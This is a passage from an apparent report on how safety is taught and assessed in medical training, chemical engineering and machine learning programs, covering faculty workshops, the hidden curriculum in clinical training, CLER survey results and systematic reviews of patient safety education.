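Specialty boards test doctors again after residency. Tsimtsiou and colleagues note that the American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella organization for the 24 boards, requires competencies in quality improvement both to gain certification and to keep it. The process of keeping it, often called maintenance of certification, can reach doctors who trained before their schools taught patient safety, which a rule about degrees or residencies can't do. The Institute of Medicine went further in 1999, when it asked licensing bodies to re-examine doctors periodically.

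A doctor can typically meet a quality-improvement requirement with a project, which comes closer to measuring behavior than a written question does. For example, a family doctor might count how many diabetic patients are overdue for an eye examination, start sending reminders, and count again.

Many doctors objected to these requirements, complaining that the projects took time away from patients, duplicated work their hospitals already demanded, and had little evidence behind them. Some also distrusted the boards for both setting the requirements and collecting the fees. In 2015 the American Board of Internal Medicine, the largest of the boards, suspended its practice assessment and patient safety requirements and apologized.

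The complaint about duplication is convincing for hospital doctors who already work on improvement projects and gain little by documenting another one for a board. It is weaker for doctors in small private practices, where nobody else may ask for such work. The dispute also suggests that safety requirements are harder to impose on established doctors than on students. Medical students have to answer the safety questions on Step 2 CK even if they dislike them, while practicing doctors pay the boards' fees and can organize against the boards.

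### How many countries put safety in licensing

Most countries have not made patient safety competencies a condition of a license. Of the 108 countries that responded to WHO's survey of governments, 13% (about 14) had built them into licensing and relicensing, 21% were working on it, and 57% had not started. There was no information for the other 9%. If no other country has done so, those 14 are about 7% of WHO's members.

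Aldardeir and colleagues give the figure as 14% of the one-fifth of countries that teach patient safety, which would be only about three countries. Both the percentage and the denominator appear to be mistakes. WHO reports 14% in the same chapter, but for countries with patient safety training centers below the national level.

The 14 countries (13%) that link safety competencies to a license may not all examine people on safety, because a government can make that link in other ways. Singapore, for example, requires doctors to complete continuing education when they renew their certificates. Only about 10% of countries require regular assessment of health workers' safety competencies, and another 26% recommend it.

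### Why the engineering examinations matter less

US states require doctors and nurses to have a license to practice, but most states exempt engineers who work only on their employer's plant or products. Most chemical engineers in industry do this kind of work. Civil engineers need a license much more often because they design structures and systems for the public, such as bridges and water systems.

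Candidate numbers reflect this. The table uses counts of first-time candidates for the year to September 2025 from NCEES's *Squared* (2026) and combines the counts for specialized examinations within mechanical and civil engineering.

| Discipline | Fundamentals of Engineering | Principles and Practice | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1,873 | 451 | 24% |
| Mechanical | 11,552 | 3,440 | 30% |
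| Civil | 16,639 | 13,216 | 79% |

The last column only roughly indicates how many people finish the process, because different people took the two examinations that year. Still, chemical engineers seem far less likely than civil engineers to go on to the second examination. Mechanical engineers, many of whom also work for manufacturers, resemble the chemical engineers.

A chemical engineering department can safely ignore even the first examination. Of the 1,873 candidates, 1,654 held accredited engineering degrees, or about nine for each of the roughly 180 US departments that the CSB counted. NCEES gives departments free reports on how their students did in each subject, but nine students' answers to a few safety questions would reveal little about the teaching. One extra failure among nine candidates would lower the pass rate by 11 percentage points, so a bad year could easily be due to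 chance.

The examinations are a weak explanation for the growth in required process safety courses since 2006, because most students can start work without taking either one. Some faculty may still use the examination outlines as a checklist. The ABET rule, by contrast, applies to a department's whole curriculum, regardless of how many students want a license.

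## Training the teachers

ABET can require every chemical engineering department to cover hazards, but departments still need professors who know how to teach them. Many faculty earned their degrees before process safety was a standard subject, and many have never worked in a plant, where they could have learned it. According to AIChE, only 32% of respondents to the 2021 survey of its magazine's readers thought their undergraduate instructors had been competent to teach process safety. The readers had graduated over several decades, so the figure may understate the competence of today's faculty.

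### Professors without plant experience

The 2023 survey of departments did not ask instructors about their careers, so Ford and colleagues searched LinkedIn and university web pages for the respondents who called themselves process safety instructors, and found work histories for 46 of them. They concluded that the concern about missing industrial experience was justified. Instructors in departments with a required safety course were less likely to have worked in industry than those in departments that only spread safety across other courses, but when they had, they had typically stayed longer.

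This doesn't mean that departments assign required courses to their least experienced people. In the 44 departments that teach safety only within other courses, just 12 respondents called themselves process safety instructors. A professor who has worked in a plant for years is probably more likely to use that title than a colleague who adds one safety problem to a thermodynamics course.

Six respondents said a required safety course was hard to staff. One wrote that most students find the subject boring and most professors are not eager to teach it. Crowl, the textbook author, says such comments have not changed since 1990, even though far more materials and workshops are now available. This is one person's recollection, but Crowl led faculty workshops for about 30 years and must have heard many such complaints. The problem probably persists because departments keep hiring people straight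 from research, so each generation of faculty has to learn the subject from scratch.

Another respondent doubted that universities should try to teach all of process safety. This instructor argued that much of it is about running a plant, and that the people who run plants can teach it better. That is reasonable for a graduate who joins a large company like Dow, but learning from plant staff would not have helped at T2 Laboratories, where nobody understood the hazard well enough to explain it to a new engineer.

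### Inside a CCPS workshop

CCPS tries to close the gap by taking professors to plants. Companies have hosted workshops for them since about 1989, and the workshops are now part of AIChE's company-funded teaching initiative. According to AIChE, registration, housing and meals are free, but participants pay for travel. AIChE reported that nearly 100 professors from 81 universities enrolled in the initiative's first series of four-day workshops, which Archer Daniels Midland, Cargill, Chevron and Dow hosted in the summer of 2016.

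AIChE's *Faculty Workshop Agenda* (2023) gives the schedule for a workshop for professors that Dow hosted in Texas that June. The professors spent Tuesday learning how to test for dangerous reactions and identify flammable and toxic hazards. They applied this to an example process and did an hour-long hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of one section. On Wednesday morning they toured five areas of a working plant, for 15 minutes each, looking for safeguards. In the afternoon they estimated the consequences of an accident and discussed how many layers of protection a plant needs. Thursday covered instruments, operators' actions and relief systems, and included a panel on what Dow expects new engineers to know about process safety.

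Seventy-five minutes in a plant is too little time to train a professor as a plant engineer. Anil Gokhale, a senior director at CCPS, told AIChE's magazine that the workshops aim to equip professors to teach process safety, not to give them advanced knowledge. Earlier workshops did this less well. In Flodman (2023), *Closing the Gap Between Industry Needs and Academic Training*, a University of Nebraska professor who now helps run the workshops recalls that host companies controlled most of the technical content, and that participants did not always see how to use it in a course.

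When the workshops moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, the organizers rebuilt them around six questions from Crowl and Louvar's textbook: what the hazards are, what could go wrong, how bad it could be, how often it could happen, how large the resulting risk is, and how to control it. In-person workshops have kept this structure, and some now also spend more time on course planning. Dow's schedule had 50 minutes on fitting the material into existing courses, while the schedule AIChE (2024) published for a BASF workshop had three half-hour sessions on it.

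The workshops encourage professors to make small changes to problems they already teach. For instance, a class on fluid flow can calculate how much liquid would escape from a leaking tank. Flodman points out that a professor can do this without the department's permission or any change to the degree. That makes the changes easy to introduce, but they are easily lost when someone else takes over the course.

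Ford and colleagues collected advice from a panel of instructors, who suggested ways to prevent this. A department can appoint a safety champion and hold a summer retreat where faculty check that each course covers its share of the safety material. It can also remind people who take over a course of the safety content that colleagues expect but nobody has written down.

### Whether the workshops changed courses

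In 2021, 145 professors who had attended workshops between 2016 and 2020 answered a follow-up survey. Flodman reports that 91% had added workshop content to a course, and 87% said the workshop had prompted them to add process safety content. They answered at least a year after attending, so they were describing what they had done rather than what they hoped to do.

The true share of attendees who changed a course is probably lower than 91%, because professors who had changed nothing had less reason to reply. AIChE's *Faculty Summer Vacations Focused on Safety*, which appears to date from about 2019, counted 530 attendees since 2015, so probably no more than about a quarter of them responded. If none of the others changed a course, the share would be about 25%. "Adding content" could also mean adding a single homework problem, and the survey did not test students.

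Flodman's own department, at Nebraska, made a bigger change by creating a required process safety course. Flodman had attended a Chevron workshop in 2014 and two more in 2016, one of them with the department chair. The chair's attendance probably helped, because a new required course needs the department's support. Most participants in the 2016 series must have attended without a colleague who could help win that support, since the average was little more than one professor per university.

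### Preparing doctors to teach patient safety

Most medical faculty treat patients, so they know the workplace, but many trained before medical schools taught how systems fail. Aldardeir and colleagues found that only one of the 28 studies they reviewed, a US study, described how a school had prepared its teachers. Some schools worked around the shortage of trained faculty by having residents or other students teach. One recruited a lawyer with experience of medical cases to teach alongside doctors.

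The same review cites WHO for the claim that only 14% of countries have enough training capacity, but that figure probably refers to local training centers. The 2012 survey of US and Canadian medical schools is better evidence of the problem, since most respondents cited a shortage of trained faculty.

Train-the-trainer programs prepare people to teach a subject they were not trained in, and can teach them the basics quickly. *Development of a Train-the-Trainer Quality Improvement Curriculum* (Sonstein and Hommel, 2024) describes a two-hour workshop for 23 faculty in medicine, nursing and related professions. The median score on a knowledge test rose from 36% before the workshop to 77% a month later. Passing such a test does not mean that someone will go on to teach the subject.

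Longer programs ask participants to complete a project. The Association of American Medical Colleges created Teaching for Quality in 2012 to prepare clinical faculty to teach quality improvement and patient safety. In the original design, up to 30 people from one institution spent 15 to 18 months finding a gap in their teaching, designing a project to fill it, carrying it out and presenting the results. The association has since relaunched the program as a virtual course, in which participants must design and present a teaching activity to earn a certificate (AAMC's *Teaching for Quality (Te4Q)*).

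*Delivering the AAMC "Teaching for Quality" Program through a Community-Based GME Collaborative* (Church, Corser and colleagues, 2018) describes an adaptation of the program for a group of Michigan hospitals. Thirty-four people enrolled in two cohorts. Five withdrew, mostly because they changed jobs or had too much other work, and the rest produced 26 projects. Only about half of the projects developed or tested teaching on quality and safety. Others dealt with problems such as waiting times for surgery. Those projects may help patients, but they don't give students a new course.

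The American Medical Association ran a larger program in health systems science, a subject that includes patient safety. *Health Systems Science Scholars Program* (Santen, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the 2019–2022 cohorts. In these cohorts, 108 people from 72 of the 155 US medical schools completed a year of workshops and mentoring. Participants' average confidence in assessing students on the subject rose from 2.11 to 3.05 on a four-point scale. However, they gave both ratings at the end of the program, when they may have underestimated how much they knew before it.

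The evaluation also counts the participants' projects as organizational results, the top Kirkpatrick level, although only 52 of the 108 were complete, 28 were under way and 28 were still being planned. The association had turned away 67 applicants, and comparing what their schools and the participants' schools taught a year later would have been more informative, although the association may have accepted the stronger applicants.

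*The Teachers of Quality Academy* (Walsh, Lazorick and colleagues, 2019) compared 27 people who completed a program at East Carolina University with 30 who did not take part. The program combines 12 online IHI modules with six in-person sessions and a project (East Carolina University, *Teachers of Quality Academy*). Participants' ratings of their own knowledge and skills rose significantly more than the comparison group's. Participants also published more on the subject and advanced further in their careers, but ambitious people may have been more likely to join.

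### Time, promotion and colleagues

The medical school at the University of California, San Francisco pays for a fifth of the working hours of about 60 doctors so that they can teach. Each doctor teaches clinical skills and guides five or six students through a 14-month project to improve care. Lau, Pierluissi and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging early medical education and health systems improvement* that most of these doctors start with no training in improvement work. They take a four-hour workshop, get help planning their projects months ahead, and watch short videos before teaching each topic.

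From 2016 to 2023, 119 doctors took part. Every student team completed at least one full improvement cycle, whereas few residents' projects did so at most of the hospitals that ACGME visited. The paper's figure of 134,400 student hours spent on projects probably measures scheduled time rather than work done, because it is almost exactly the number of students multiplied by the 105 hours on the timetable.

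UCSF's staffing would be expensive to copy. Sixty people at a fifth of their time equal 12 full-time posts, for about 330 students at once. Lau and colleagues don't know whether the program would succeed without that funding, and even with it, many of the doctors find it hard to teach improvement. Programs that can't pay for teachers' time have to secure it another way. In Michigan, the organizers showed hospital leaders a month-by-month estimate of the work and had each participant sign a four-page contract.

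Promotion gives doctors another reason to take part. Between 2020 and 2024, 22% of the UCSF teachers moved into leadership posts in quality improvement or hospital operations. About a quarter of current and former teachers have joined the university's academy of medical educators, which can speed up promotion. But of 30 teachers who chose to leave the program, 13 had moved up to other jobs in the institution. UCSF trained 49 new teachers between 2020 and 2023, so a program like this has to keep training people long after it starts.

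A local group of teachers makes those departures less damaging. UCSF's teachers meet monthly and grade the work of each other's students, so a newcomer has colleagues to ask. The University of Missouri's large group of trained faculty similarly protected its medical school. A chemical engineering department can't do anything on that scale, but it can have two people teach the safety course together, as the panel of instructors recommended.

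Outside programs that train teachers may not last. The American Medical Association ended its program after the 2023 cohort, so a school that relied on it for new teachers now needs another source.

### Who could teach machine learning students

Machine learning professors can get some practical experience more easily than chemical engineering professors, because they can run and test a language model on a university's computers, while a refinery can't be set up in a classroom. Machine learning professors are more likely to lack experience with a system that has millions of users, including how a company decides to release a model and responds when something goes wrong. Most have probably never done a formal hazard analysis.

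Company staff know about releases and incidents, but they have an interest in students thinking well of their employers. Safety engineers in other departments know hazard analysis but may not know how language models fail. Doctoral students working on AI safety may know the latest research best, but they leave within a few years. A machine learning professor and a safety engineer could cover most of the subject by teaching together, and each would learn from the other.

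Professors who don't want to teach a whole course could start with small changes, as in the CCPS workshops. The chemical engineering examples in the table come from Flodman, and the machine learning ones are illustrations.

| Question | Chemical engineering course | Machine learning course |
|---|---|---|
| What are the hazards? | Identify the hazards of the chemicals in a material balance problem | Identify private or dangerous information in a training set |
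| How bad could it be? | Calculate how much escapes from a leaking tank | Estimate how many people would get a wrong answer before anyone switched the model off |
| How do we control the risk? | Model the flow through a relief device | Measure how many harmful answers a filter blocks, and how many harmless ones |

The best-known recent training efforts in AI are mostly for people other than machine learning professors. The American Federation of Teachers' academy is for schoolteachers, Anthropic's fellowship is for researchers, and BlueDot Impact's courses are for individuals. Some participants may later teach at universities, but preparing them to do so is not the main purpose of any of the three. There doesn't seem to be an established program that prepares machine learning professors to teach safety the way CCPS prepares chemical engineering professors.

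Such a program could begin with a few days at an AI company, where professors follow one model from testing to release and study how staff handled a real incident. Several companies should take turns hosting, and universities should send professors in pairs, ideally with a department chair. If too many people applied, the organizers could choose by lottery and, a year later, compare the courses taught by those who attended with those taught by applicants who weren't chosen. Neither CCPS nor the American Medical Association seems to have tried such a test.

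## The hidden curriculum in clinical training

The hidden curriculum is what trainees learn from how the people around them behave, rather than from their courses. A medical school can train its faculty to teach patient safety, but students also learn from senior doctors who aren't trying to teach them.

### Hafferty's argument

The term "hidden curriculum" comes from research on ordinary schools. According to *What We Don't Know We Are Teaching* (2006), Philip Jackson coined it in 1968, arguing that to succeed, pupils must learn a school's informal rules as well as its official ones. The medical sociologist Frederic Hafferty helped bring the idea into medicine with *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* (1994), a response to calls for more ethics teaching. The paper argues that most of what forms a doctor's professional identity lies outside the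 formal curriculum, so ethics courses are only a small part of students' moral training.

Hafferty (1998), in *Beyond curriculum reform*, divided medical training into three parts. The formal curriculum is the official one. The informal curriculum is unplanned teaching between individuals, such as a surgeon's remark to a student. The hidden curriculum lies in the organization's customs and shared assumptions. Many later writers use "hidden curriculum" for both the informal and hidden parts, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A hospital can deal with one surgeon who shouts at residents for reporting errors, but removing that surgeon won't be enough if nobody ever answers the reports.

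In a simpler comparison, Hafferty told the AAMC that drivers know both the posted speed limit and how fast they can go without getting a ticket.

### How a resident learns not to report

Suppose a resident who was taught in class to report errors sees a patient receive the wrong dose of a drug and files a report. The senior doctor on the case angrily demands to know who wrote it, and the safety office never replies. The resident now expects another report to cause trouble and change nothing. When another dose goes wrong without hurting anyone, the resident corrects it and doesn't report it. First-year residents notice and conclude that their colleagues don't bother with reports.

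The resident would still pass a written test on the lesson, but has changed their estimate of how much reporting could harm them and what it achieves. A hospital that stops senior doctors from punishing residents for reports can therefore still discourage reporting by ignoring the reports. In the last cycle of CLER, ACGME's program of hospital visits, most residents had heard nothing back about their reports.

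### Experiments and surveys on speaking up

The best evidence that a senior doctor's manner can silence a trainee is a randomized trial, *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014). Researchers used a surgical simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon used an encouraging script with 28 students, including lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard a discouraging script, with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon then told every student to cut without burning first.

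In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with eight (30%) in the discouraged group. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be large. All the students had learned the same rule, and the groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training.

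The trial measured the effect of one surgeon in one simulated operation, not the effect of years in a hospital. Students might speak up more often if a real patient were at risk, or less often if the surgeon were going to grade them.

*Role-modeling and medical error disclosure* (2014) surveyed 884 residents and medical students, 55% of those contacted, about disclosing errors to patients. Training in how to respond to errors was associated with better attitudes to disclosure (a standardized effect of 0.32), as was exposure to good role models (0.26). Exposure to bad role models was associated with worse attitudes (−0.26). Bad role models therefore seem to offset most, but not all, of the benefit of training.

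Exposure to bad role models was also associated with higher odds that trainees had been less than open about a harmful error of their own (odds ratio 1.37). This doesn't prove that the role models caused the behavior, because trainees who have hidden an error may be more likely to remember, or claim, that their seniors did the same.

Many trainees do speak up, and patients benefit. *Poor resident-attending intraoperative communication may compromise patient safety* describes a 2010 survey of 38 surgical trainees and 23 senior doctors at one teaching institution. About three-quarters of them recalled a case in which a trainee prevented harm by speaking up. One such case was enough to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show how often trainees stayed silent.

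Students may also reach the wards with little formal safety teaching for the hidden curriculum to undo. Pappa, Xymitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety ‘Through Undergraduate Medical Students' Eyes’*, surveyed 638 students at a Greek medical school, with a response rate of about a third. The students rated their knowledge of how to report an error at 1.8 out of 5, and those in the clinical years rated theirs hardly higher than preclinical students did (1.9 against 1.8). Just over half feared a culture of blame. But attitudes to safety were no worse in the clinical years, which counts against the idea that hospital experience always erodes them. The survey didn't follow the same students over time, though, and a questionnaire can't show how they would act in front of an angry surgeon.

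### The Lucian Leape Institute's report

The most prominent call to change the culture of medical schools was *Unmet Needs* (2010), from the Lucian Leape Institute, a think tank named after a researcher who had worked on the Harvard study of hospital injuries. It presents the conclusions of a panel of medical educators, students, patients and others. The report describes hospitals as among the most hierarchical settings in American society outside the military, and argues that students who suffer or witness disrespect later treat others the same way.

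In a survey of 1,853 students at six Pennsylvania medical schools in 1992 and 1993, 61% said they had seen colleagues on the medical team do something they considered unethical, and 62% believed that some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared. Students who had behaved unethically to fit in, or for fear of a poor evaluation, were twice as likely to report this erosion. In national surveys of graduating students from 2004 to 2008, between 12.7% and 16.7% said that someone had publicly belittled or humiliated them, most often clinical faculty or residents.

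These figures show that mistreatment was common, but not that it made care less safe. The Pennsylvania survey was also more than 15 years old by 2010 and covered a single state.

In the first of its 12 recommendations, the panel asked deans and hospital leaders to make a culture of safety and respect their highest priority. It also asked the accreditors of medical schools and residencies to set expectations for that culture. ACGME did something close to this two years later, when it launched CLER. Kevin Weiss, who went on to lead CLER, had been on the panel.

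### What CLER found about fatigue and asking for help

CLER visitors asked residents what they would do if they were exhausted with two hours of work left. They also asked about supervision and whether senior doctors made it uncomfortable to ask for help. The table gives the percentage of residents and fellows at the median site. Visitors began asking about discomfort in seeking help in the second cycle, so that row covers 158 sites, while the other rows cover 96.

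| Residents and fellows who | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep working until they handed over their patients, though impaired by fatigue | 26.8% | 46.5% | 45.7% | 46.2% |
| Had met a senior doctor who made them uncomfortable asking for help | – | 44.9% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| Had been, or seen a colleague, in a situation with inadequate supervision | 18.3% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
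| Had felt pressure to compromise their honesty to satisfy an authority figure | 14.3% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Considered the site supportive of people raising concerns about honesty in reporting | 96.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 93.6% |

The fatigue figure jumped between the first two cycles and then barely moved. Residents may have become more willing to work while exhausted, or more willing to admit it. Reports of poor supervision rose and ratings of support fell at the same time, but this doesn't settle the question, because it could mean either that hospitals got worse or that residents became franker. Pressure to be dishonest did not rise, and was lowest in the final cycle.

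Program directors underestimated how many exhausted residents would keep working. Across all the sites in the fourth cycle, 43.5% of residents said they would, but only 12.5% of directors expected this. About two-thirds of directors thought a resident would tell a supervisor and expect to go off duty immediately, but only about a third of residents said they would do so. Women were more likely than men to say they would keep working (49.2% versus 37.9%).

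Program directors were much more accurate about the trouble residents had asking for help. About 46% believed that their residents had met a senior doctor who made them uncomfortable, close to the 43% of residents who reported it. Koh and colleagues found that residents worried about bothering the senior doctor, seeming unprepared, or facing criticism and humiliation. The problem was often worse with consultants, the specialists whom residents call for advice, than with the doctors supervising them. Directors evidently already knew about this part of the hidden curriculum, so making them aware of it would not have been enough to fix it.

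The high ratings for support are compatible with the other answers, despite the apparent contradiction. One reason is that the question on support covered only raising concerns about honesty in reporting. A resident can feel safe doing that but still dread phoning a particular consultant at 3 a.m.

One question is also about the site as a whole, while the other is about whether a resident has met even one intimidating doctor. If a resident deals with 30 senior doctors, and each has a 2% chance of being intimidating, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A hospital where 98% of senior doctors are approachable could therefore produce almost the same figure that CLER found. The true share of intimidating doctors is unknown, and visitors heard complaints of disrespectful behavior at nearly every site, but the calculation shows that a few people can affect a large share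 of trainees.

A hospital can also have good systems that residents don't use. Nearly 80% of residents agreed that their site had successful systems to protect patients from the risks of fatigue. Some of them must also have said they would keep working while exhausted, perhaps because a colleague would have to take over their patients.

### Attempts to change it

*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomized trial of the obvious remedy, a workshop that teaches people to speak up. The workshop did not produce the improvement the researchers wanted. The participants were practicing anesthesiologists at a simulation center in Boston, who faced simulated problems caused by a surgeon, a nurse or another anesthesiologist.

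In the earlier trial, by contrast, changing the surgeon's script had a large effect within a single operation. The two trials involved different people and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a hospital with a limited budget should start with the senior doctors. Trainees seem to agree. The Greek students wanted their professors to act as role models, and *Learning Through Experience* reports that residents named role models and a strong local safety culture as the main things that help them disclose errors.

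But the surgeon in the trial was following a script, and it would be much harder to get hundreds of senior doctors to behave that way on a busy night. CLER's results are discouraging, since the share of residents who had met an intimidating doctor hardly changed over three cycles of questions about asking for help. CLER gave hospitals feedback without penalties, so its results don't show what a binding rule would have achieved.

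Rules can change habits when the behavior is easy to count. At the institution that required every first-year resident to file a safety report, reporting also rose among senior residents, who were exempt from the rule and may have been copying their juniors. A similar rule for respect is harder to write, because a hospital can't easily count the questions that residents were afraid to ask.

### Unsafe laboratories beside safety lectures

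University laboratories play the same role for science and engineering students that hospital wards play for medical students. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured one of his eyes in a chemistry laboratory explosion. The Chemical Safety Board, which also investigated the T2 explosion, found that the professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams for the explosive compound the students were making, but only by word of mouth, and nobody checked that students followed it. Two students had made about 10 grams, or 100 times the limit.

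The same research groups had already had two near misses, but the university had no good system for recording them and sharing the lessons. A student there could reasonably have concluded that the limit was optional. One accident in graduate chemistry research can't show how common such habits are in chemical engineering, but it illustrates how a professor's everyday supervision can undermine a safety lecture, since a student who has just learned to assess hazards may join a laboratory where nobody asks for an assessment.

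### What machine learning students may absorb

Hafferty suggested looking for a school's hidden curriculum in four places. The examples in the table are illustrations, not findings.

| Where to look | Hospital | Machine learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Residents may call for help at any time, but nobody acts when a consultant refuses | Projects must check data for private information, but nobody asks to see the check |
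| Evaluation | The surgeon a resident would have to challenge also grades the resident | The grade depends only on accuracy |
| Spending | The safety office has too few staff to answer reports | Students get computing time to train a model but none to look for failures |
| Slang | Doctors call residents who ask for help "weak" | Students call safety testing "box-ticking" |

Highly cited papers offer some evidence of what machine learning rewards. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 such papers from two leading conferences and reported in 2022 that only 15% explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. Students who treat these papers as models could easily learn that considering harms is not part of their work. However, the newest papers in the sample date from 2019. In 2020, one of the two conferences, NeurIPS, began asking authors to address the wider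 effects of their work, so more recent papers may give a different impression. The study also did not examine what students learned from the papers.

Grading by accuracy can reward the more dangerous of two models. Suppose students build pharmacy chatbots, and the instructor tests each one on 1,000 questions, 20 of which involve dangerous drug interactions. One student's model scores 96% but gets all 20 of those wrong, while another's scores 95% and gets them all right. If every assignment is graded this way, students have little reason to look for the errors that matter most, whatever they were taught in the lecture on safety. The instructor could fix this by grading the 20 questions separately.

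The effects of deadlines and hiring are more speculative. A student who discovers the night before a deadline that some test questions were also in the training data can report it and accept a lower score, or submit the inflated score and get a better mark if nobody checks. Students who think employers care mostly about benchmark scores (results on standard tests) will probably spend their time on those. Some AI companies also recruit people for safety work, which would give students a reason to spend time on safety instead.

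Doctoral students and interns are probably more exposed to the hidden curriculum than undergraduates. Like residents, they work for someone who can help or harm their career. Undergraduates are mostly assessed through a grading scheme, which a department can change much more easily than a supervisor's habits.

A machine learning department could test some of this by adapting the surgical trial. After students learn never to tune a model on the final test data, a teaching assistant would tell them to do it, acting encouraging with half the students and dismissive with the rest. The instructor would count how many in each group objected and explain the experiment afterward.

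## Whether safety teaching changes behavior and outcomes

Courses in patient safety usually improve trainees' knowledge and self-reported attitudes. There is some evidence that they change what trainees do, but very little that teaching alone makes patients safer. In chemical engineering, there doesn't seem to be any study linking what engineers learned in their degrees to how many accidents happened where they later worked.

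### Reviews of patient safety teaching, 2007 to 2026

Most of the evidence in medicine comes from systematic reviews, which collect all the studies that meet stated criteria. According to Tsimtsiou and colleagues, Boonyasai and colleagues did the first such review on this subject in 2007. They reviewed 39 quality improvement curricula for clinicians and found that learners gained knowledge.

Wong, Etchells and colleagues (2010), in *Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees*, found 41 curricula for medical students and residents. Thirteen changed how local staff delivered care, and seven significantly improved a process of care they had targeted. The review gives these as 32% and 17% of all 41, but only 27 of the reports included an evaluation, and among those the shares are 48% and 26%.

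Two later reviews focused more on how researchers had measured success. *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2011) covered only students and included just seven studies. *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee physicians* (Kirkman, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2015) included 26 studies, 11 of students and 15 of residents or other trainee doctors.

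| Review | Studies | Designs | Highest outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2010) | 41 curricula, 27 with an evaluation | Mostly small, with a median of 41 participants | Processes of care |
| Nie and colleagues (2011) | 7 | Before-and-after surveys, one with a control group | Knowledge, skills and attitudes |
| Kirkman and colleagues (2015) | 26 | 18 before-and-after (4 with a control group), 5 with measurements only afterward, 1 randomized trial | Changes in the organization, in 6 studies |
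| Aldardeir and colleagues (2025) | 28 | 13 before-and-after, 9 with measurements only afterward, 6 others | Behavior |
| Tsimtsiou and colleagues (2025) | 74 curricula | A map of what programs teach | Effects not assessed |

Kirkman and colleagues split the top Kirkpatrick level into level 4a, which covers changes to an organization or its care, and level 4b, which covers benefits to patients. None of the 26 studies assessed patient benefit, so when they report in their summary that no study demonstrated it, this does not mean that the courses failed.

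The reviews also apply the higher levels generously. The six studies at level 4a were placed there because participants took part in improvement work. In one, residents had proposed 20 projects, and half were under way. Level 3 is meant to indicate changed behavior, but one study qualified because 85% of students said they would speak up about safety concerns. The surgical simulator trial found that whether students actually speak up can depend on the surgeon's manner. Only seven of the 16 studies at level 3 assessed behavior objectively. Aldardeir and colleagues likewise place two studies at level 3, although they list satisfaction, knowledge, attitudes and confidence as the measures.

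Quality improvement courses appear to have better evidence. *Quality Improvement Education for Health Professionals*, by Starr, Kautz and colleagues, reviewed 99 studies published up to 2013, and 53% of them measured something clinically relevant. But 80% of the courses required a project, so the clinical measure may often show only whether that project worked. A team of residents with a good coach could get ward staff to wash their hands more often and still never try anything similar again.

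There are few meta-analyses, which pool the numbers from separate studies. *Effect of patient safety education interventions on patient safety culture* (Agbar, Zhang and Wu, 2023) combined 16 studies of courses for health professionals. The results were generally positive, although the effect may need repeated training to last, and a culture of blame remained common. Safety culture was measured by surveying staff about their workplace, and although it may well affect harm to patients, the surveys don't measure that harm.

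*Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety* (2026) found 20 studies that were too different from each other to pool. *Effectiveness of Educational Interventions to Develop Patient Safety Competencies* (De Rezende, Morais and colleagues, 2025) set out to examine nursing students' knowledge, skills, behavior and attitudes, so its scope also excluded patient outcomes.

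### Why the studies are weak

In the typical study, students answer a questionnaire, take the course, and answer the same questionnaire again. Scores can rise because students remember the questions, or because they learned something on the wards in the same weeks. A control group would address both problems, but only five of the 26 studies Kirkman and colleagues reviewed had one, including the randomized trial. That trial compared two online courses for 371 new doctors, and for practical reasons the researchers did not assess behavior in the same way in both groups.

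Teachers often write the questionnaires themselves. In all seven studies that Nie and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had written their own questionnaire and had not checked its reliability. Students can also usually guess which answers the teacher wants. Kirkman and colleagues found seven studies that assessed safety skills, all of which relied on learners to rate themselves.

Follow-up is usually short, which matters because people forget. In one US study of 51 students on surgical rotations, the average knowledge score rose from 29% to 74% after a two-hour session. When the researchers retested students one to 12 months later, the average had fallen to 49%, a loss of more than half the gain. Only three of the 26 studies in Kirkman and colleagues' review had longer-term follow-up like this.

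People's intentions are also a poor guide to their behavior. A Dutch study followed 33 trainee doctors for six months after a two-day course. Their attitudes and intentions toward reporting incidents improved, as measured by questionnaire, but their actual reporting did not improve significantly. With only 33 people, the study could have missed a modest change.

Volunteer participants and unanswered surveys probably also make the results look better than they are. One of the courses for medical students was optional and had 18 participants, who presumably already cared about the subject. In a British study of 263 junior doctors, 38% answered the follow-up survey after six weeks. The doctors who found the teaching useful were probably more likely to reply.

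Publication bias adds to this. Professors have little reason to write about a course that changed nothing, and journals have little reason to publish such an article. The share of successes in any of these reviews is therefore probably too high, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful courses went unreported.

Accreditation may contribute to the lack of evidence about whether safety courses prevent harm. Researchers cited educational standards as a reason for the course in nine of the 17 US studies that Kirkman and colleagues found. A program that creates a course to satisfy a standard has to show only that the course exists. Finding out whether it prevents harm would cost far more than teaching it.

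Evaluation methods have improved less than one might hope. Zisovska, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and evaluating a proof-of-concept patient safety training programme for health workers*, judged a four-day workshop in North Macedonia by what participants knew immediately afterward. Upreti Oli, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of observational tools for advancing patient safety learning*, started with 10,203 articles on students who observe safety in real clinical settings and kept eight, none of which had measured what students knew about safety beforehand.

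One of the better studies, *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety*, describes 16 hours of teaching at four Australian medical schools. The researchers repeated a standard questionnaire 12 months after the teaching ended and found that four of nine attitudes had improved. One of the four concerned the danger of long working hours, which students might also have learned about by working long hours themselves.

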